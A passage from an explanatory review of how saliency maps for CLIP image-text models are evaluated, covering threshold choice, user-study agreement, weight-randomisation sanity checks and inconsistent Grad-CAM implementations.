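LeGrad's second place is hard to interpret because LeGrad ran on a different network, the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Its 7 × 7 grid is coarser than the ResNet's, which probably put LeGrad at a disadvantage. The networks may also differ in which concepts they recognise. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) applied one map method to two CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. On MSCOCO, the brightest patch fell inside the correct box 79.0% of the time for OpenAI's model and 63.3% for one trained on LAION, a public collection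 of web images. This 15.7-point difference is almost twice the gap between CLIP Surgery and LeGrad on ArtDL.

Even within one network, a low score may not mean that the map is wrong. On ArtDL, Grad-CAM found 38.5% of medium objects at the lower IoU threshold but only 27.9% of large ones, whereas every other method did best on large objects. Its maps may cover only part of a large figure, such as the face. Such a map fails the box test, but it would be faithful if CLIP recognised the figure by its face.

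### Choosing the threshold

Schneider turned maps into boxes using brightness thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and reported each method's best result on the test images. Someone with a new painting and no hand-drawn boxes can't choose the threshold this way, although she calls the evaluation threshold-independent.

With thousands of boxes, picking the best of a few thresholds probably inflates the scores only slightly. But it also hides how sensitive a method is to the threshold, which is a greater problem. Suppose method A gets 50% of the boxes right at a threshold of 0.4 but only 20% at 0.3 and 0.5, while method B gets 45% at all three. A wins the comparison, but B is the better choice for anyone who doesn't know the right threshold in advance. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of paintings would be fairer, and plotting accuracy against the threshold would show the difference between A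 and B.

The test also favours flat maps. Suppose an object covers ten patches, and two maps both give the background a value of zero. The first map gives all ten object patches 0.9, while the second gives one of them 1.0 and the other nine 0.15. At a threshold of 0.2, the first map marks the whole object and the second marks only a tenth of it, although both rank every object patch above the background. *Grad-ECLIP* attributes CLIP Surgery's poor deletion results to its near-uniform maps, which should therefore help CLIP Surgery on this test.

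A fixed threshold can also limit the IoU score. Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 75% on chest X-rays, where their method reached an average IoU of 22.6%. If this cut-off is a percentile, every map marks a quarter of the image, so even a perfect map of an abnormality that covers 5% of the image can't score above 20%.

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* uses two measures that don't need a threshold. The first is whether the brightest patch lies inside the box. The second, energy, is the share of the map's positive values inside the box. If the positive values add up to 6 inside and 2 outside, the energy is 0.75. Energy still needs a baseline, because a uniform map gets 0.60 for an object that fills 60% of the picture and 0.02 for one that fills 2%.

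### Rankings by people

In Schneider's second study, 33 people looked at seven paintings, each with two queries. For each query, they marked the regions they considered relevant, then ranked the seven methods' maps by how well they matched those regions. Most participants had only basic knowledge of art history.

CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM had the best average ranks, and the Grad-CAM family came last. Schneider measured agreement between participants with Kendall's W. If $m$ people rank $n$ maps and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that map $i$ receives, then

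$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all the sums are equal. Suppose two people rank three maps 1, 2, 3 and a third person ranks them 1, 3, 2. The sums are 3, 7 and 8, and W is 12 × 14/(9 × 24), or 0.78.

Agreement (W) was high for "flower" in a Monet (0.83), "snake" (0.71) and "left foot" (0.62). It was low for "lustful" and "Sphinx", which Schneider attributes to the ambiguity of these concepts. But W also depends on the maps. If all seven maps for "lustful" were equally bad, people would rank them almost at random even if they agreed on what the word meant. Comparing the regions that participants drew would distinguish these explanations, because they drew them before seeing any map.

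High agreement among participants doesn't make their judgements correct. The Ingres painting used for "left foot" contains three left feet, but participants seem to have marked only the most prominent one. In a Botticelli painting, they often mistook other women for the Virgin Mary.

Schneider's two studies ranked the methods in a similar order, which she takes as a sign that small user studies can support comparisons between methods. That seems reasonable for plausibility, which both studies measure, but neither tests faithfulness, because the participants compared the maps with their own drawings rather than with CLIP's behaviour. They would probably have ranked a map of the water around the ouzel last, even if CLIP had relied on it. The students who guessed captions from ConVis maps and the 200 people who judged maps made with and without OSP also worked towards answers set by people.

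### A missing concept or a failed method

In some cases in Schneider's study, every method produced a poor map. In Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, a thief hangs on either side of Christ. For the query "thief", ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weakly highlighted both men, while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of the thief on the right. Schneider concludes that CLIP doesn't encode "thief" as a visual concept that carries over to such paintings, and that no saliency method can recover what the model doesn't encode.

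The general principle is sound, but a poor map is weak evidence that a concept is missing. LeGrad's map came from a different network, which may explain why it disagrees with the others. The wording of the query may also have produced a poor map. Schneider notes that "thief" could mean a masked burglar, but she reports no map for a more specific phrase, such as "a thief crucified beside Christ".

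One can look for the concept without making a map:

1. Collect crucifixion scenes with and without the thieves, and check whether the image-text score for the query separates them.
2. If it doesn't, train a linear classifier on the image embeddings. If the classifier succeeds on new paintings, CLIP encodes something that distinguishes the scenes and the query fails to capture it. If it fails despite plenty of examples, the concept is probably missing.
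3. If the score does separate the scenes, cover the thieves and compute it again. If the score falls sharply but the map was dark on the thieves, the method failed. If the score hardly changes, CLIP was responding to something else, such as the wider landscape in pictures with three crosses.

Another approach is to keep the method fixed and change the model. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* divides the image-text score among pairs of one image patch and one piece of the caption. Adding up the pairs for "clock" gives a map for that word. The researchers trained the LAION model further on MSCOCO's captions with CLIP's usual loss and no boxes. The share of maps with the brightest patch in the correct box rose from 63.3% to 83.2%. Since the method stayed the same, many of the original errors came from the model. The further training may have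 taught the model new concepts or made it rely more on the objects themselves.

*Grad-ECLIP* includes a similar example with a chest X-ray. The map for the original CLIP covered a whole lobe of the lung. After CLIP was trained further on X-rays, the map marked the abnormality.

Localisation scores for the same model can vary widely between saliency methods, so relying on one method can be misleading. With OpenAI's CLIP, the same study's own method placed the brightest patch in the correct box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a simpler gradient method and 21.4% for multiplying the final patch and word embeddings. Someone who had tried only the last method might have concluded that CLIP knew few of the objects in MSCOCO.

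Scores for individual concepts should be interpreted with the same care. In the LAION model, the average energy was 0.92 for "sheep" and 0.07 for "snowboard". The model may be unable to recognise snowboards, or it may recognise them by the snow and the rider, as it recognises the ouzel by the water. Snowboards are also small in many photographs, which lowers their energy. When the researchers examined the worst maps from three models, about half were of scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.

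### Scrambling the weights

A basic check on a saliency method is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do. For a neural network, the paper describes randomising all the weights, at once or in stages, and randomising one layer at a time. An edge detector fails this check because its output doesn't depend on the model's weights. Wang and colleagues note that Guided Backprop, a gradient method for classifiers, also fails.

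They also ran the check on text-query maps, using their own method, M2IB, with CLIP. M2IB adds noise to the features $f$ of an inner layer:

$$z=\lambda\odot f+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The feature passes through unchanged where $\lambda$ is 1 and is replaced entirely by noise where $\lambda$ is 0. The method searches for values of $\lambda$ that let through as little information as possible while keeping the image embedding close to the text embedding. The map is bright where $\lambda$ stays high.

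Wang and colleagues randomised CLIP's weights in stages, from the last layer to the first. The maps changed, so they consider the check passed, but they show only example maps and don't measure the change. They also observe that the changes seem larger once the randomisation reaches layer 9, where M2IB adds its noise. The final projection into the shared space comes after layer 9, and randomising it alone makes the image-text score meaningless. If the map still resembles the original after the projection is randomised, much of it doesn't depend on the query. The correlation between the two maps would measure the resemblance.

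Such checks are not yet routine for text-query maps. Schneider reports none for her seven methods. Bousselham and colleagues include a "sanity check" of LeGrad on a classifier for computer-generated birds, but none of its six measures involves random weights. LeGrad beat Grad-CAM on all six. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), which builds on M2IB, compares its method with seven others on changes in the image-text score and on computing speed.

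For text-query maps, replacing the text embedding with a random vector of the same length is a check that takes even less computation. If the map for a bird photograph still covers the bird, the method highlights prominent objects whatever the query. Swapping in the name of another object in the picture is a stricter test. With the method that pairs patches and words, the total for a word was positive inside its own object's box in 97.1% of cases and negative inside a different object's box in 65.6%, a difference that an edge detector couldn't produce.

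### How many maps "Grad-CAM" can mean

Each of these tests evaluates one implementation of a method, and the method's name may not identify which one. In Wall and colleagues' audit of Grad-CAM on vision transformers, 101 of the 175 papers reviewed cited only the original Grad-CAM or related methods for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly followed earlier work that adapted Grad-CAM to transformers, and those 26 used 13 different adaptations.

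A user has to choose a layer, one of six places inside it, and whether the weights come from the class token's gradient or the average over the patch tokens. A ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, which gives 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 combinations before the user chooses how to combine attention heads. Wall and colleagues made maps with different combinations for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from middle layers often looked more convincing than those from the last layer, where some were nearly blank.

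With CLIP, researchers must also choose which number to differentiate, which could be an image-text score or a probability over several phrases. Of the 175 papers, 54 involve vision-language models. The audit covers only papers that a keyword search found in a few conferences and one journal, so its percentages may not hold for the whole field. Some of the papers may also have accompanying code that documents their choices.

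Small implementation choices can affect a comparison. When Bousselham and colleagues left the class token out of Grad-CAM's average gradient, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 41.3% on the test that removes the darkest areas first, where higher is better. They consider both versions valid and used the better one as their baseline. Schneider's poor results for Grad-CAM have a different cause, since she ran it on a convolutional network and specified the layer.

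In 135 of the papers, Grad-CAM served only as an illustration, often to suggest that a model relies on the right part of the image. A map that covers the object is weak evidence for that claim if the researchers chose the layer whose maps best covered the object.
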